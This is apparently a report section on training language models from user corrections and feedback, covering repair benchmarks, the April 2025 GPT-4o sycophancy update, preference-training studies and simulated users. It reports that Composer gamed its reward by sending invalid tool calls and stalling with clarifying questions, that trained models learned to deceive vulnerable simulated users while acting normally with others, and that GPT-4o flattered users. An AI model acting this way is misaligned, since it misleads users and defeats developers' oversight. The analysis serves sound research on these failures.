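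Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and Eshghi (2024), in *Repairs in a Block World*, tested corrections that depend on a picture. A user tells a simulated robot arm which of ten similar blocks to pick up, the robot points to the wrong one, and the user corrects it with something like "the block to the right". To find the block, a model has to combine the first instruction, the robot's mistake and the correction. The team gave the same task to 22 people:

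| | Right block from the first instruction | Right block after a correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 68% | 75% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B, trained on the task | 16% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, without training | 26% | 50% |

The models gained more from corrections than people did, partly because they had more room to improve. People still did better with the first instruction alone than either model did after a correction. The second column covers only conversations in which the robot had made a mistake, so the two columns aren't a direct before-and-after comparison.

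Both benchmarks tested models that are far out of date, and there seem to be no published results for 2026 models on either. The closest evidence is the experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, in which models appeared to fix more faults once they saw the user's feedback, but not all of those faults were misread requests. I still expect current models to handle "No, I mean the younger sister" far better than GPT-3 did. Unmarked corrections like "What about the younger sister?" are probably harder, since models still miss many problems that users leave implicit.

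### Fewer corrections without better answers

A developer who rewards a model for drawing fewer corrections hopes that it will make fewer mistakes. But a model can earn the same reward in other ways:

| How corrections fall | What else the developer could measure |
| --- | --- |
| The answers improve | Accuracy on tasks with known answers |
| The model agrees with users more | Whether it keeps right answers when users dispute them |
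| Errors become harder to notice | Errors in a sample of answers that nobody corrected |
| The model avoids difficult work | How many tasks it attempts |

Cursor's coding model, Composer, is a real example of the last kind. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training it on live users' reactions and releasing new versions as often as every five hours. The model uses commands called tool calls for actions such as reading files. At first, the team discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by sending invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

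It also learned to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. A clarifying question is often the best response to an ambiguous request, so this would have been hard to spot in a single conversation. The team noticed because the model was making fewer and fewer edits, and they changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test because they are trying to get something done. This is a good argument for errors that users notice, but it is much weaker for errors they may miss, such as a slightly wrong total from a program that runs. In the live test where dissatisfied follow-ups fell, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%. This suggests that some of the improvement was real, though edits with hidden bugs can stay in the code too.

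Neither of the model's tricks involved deceiving users, but earlier experiments had shown that models can learn to do so. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify them and behave normally with everyone else. A developer who looked only at average results could easily miss the manipulation.

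### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product involved user ratings rather than follow-up messages. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and it became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

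Before the launch, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to those users than to the expert testers, which it later called the wrong decision. User approval had also been used to train the model, so the user trial was unlikely to reveal that the model was pleasing people in the wrong way.

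OpenAI's account does not isolate the effect of user feedback, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. The company says only that the feedback "likely" amplified the shift. But a reward based on follow-ups would carry a similar risk, because a user who gets the flattering answer they wanted has no reason to correct it.

### Does training on feedback cause sycophancy?

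According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), training on human preferences increases sycophancy if agreeable answers are more common among a model's highest-scoring answers than among its answers in general. Suppose a model gives in to a mistaken user in 20 of 100 replies, but in 5 of the 10 highest-scoring ones. Training it to produce more replies like those ten would teach it to give in more often, even if nobody intended to reward agreement.

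Whether this happens depends on the training data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training for three open model families on three benchmarks. Once the models had learned from example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

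One of the largest increases in agreement with users' stated opinions came from OLMo 3's final training stage, which rewards answers a program can verify. Agreement rose from 81.8% after preference training to 93.5% after this stage. This is surprising because such rewards have no obvious connection to pleasing users.

The study is good evidence that preference training does not cause all sycophancy. It is weaker evidence about follow-ups, because these models learned from fixed sets of compared answers, not from the reactions of live users. A developer who trains on follow-ups may well start with a model that already agrees too much, and rewarding it for avoiding complaints could make it agree even more.

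### Simulated users are too easy to please

Developers can test for these problems before release by having a language model play the user. This is cheaper than recruiting people, and developers can repeat the same test. But the test is useful only if the simulated users object when real users would.

Simulated users often don't behave like real ones. Liu and colleagues, the realsim team, had seven simulated users attempt the tasks from 1,000 real conversations with GPT-4o-mini as the chatbot. The simulated users generally gave much more praise than real users and explained their circumstances more fully. They also wrote more. Real users averaged about 21 words per message, while GPT-5.2, playing a detailed character, averaged about 300.

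Users like these are easier for a chatbot to handle. They have already explained everything and seem happy, so the chatbot rarely has to work out what "SHORTER" refers to or whether "Are you sure?" is a complaint. The researchers warn that such tests could make chatbots look better than they are.

UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, was more realistic than models that were only instructed to act like a user. The team compared how often each kind of feedback appeared in the real and simulated conversations, on a scale from 0 (the same mix) to 100 (no overlap). UserLM scored 6.7, while the other models scored between 25.4 and 45.4. But UserLM had an advantage because its training data came from WildChat, which also supplied some of the test conversations.

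Part of the difference between real and simulated users could also come from the chatbot. Many of the real users talked to older and weaker systems than GPT-4o-mini, so they may have had more to complain about. But all seven simulated users talked to the same chatbot, and UserLM's feedback was still much closer to that of real people, so the simulated users must account for much of the gap.

Replaying real users' messages avoids excessive politeness, but a logged correction may not fit the new model's response. For example, a user who wrote "No, I meant totals" was objecting to a particular chart. If the new model plots totals the first time, the correction no longer makes sense, and a model that apologises for its correct chart would be showing the sycophancy that the developer wants to detect.
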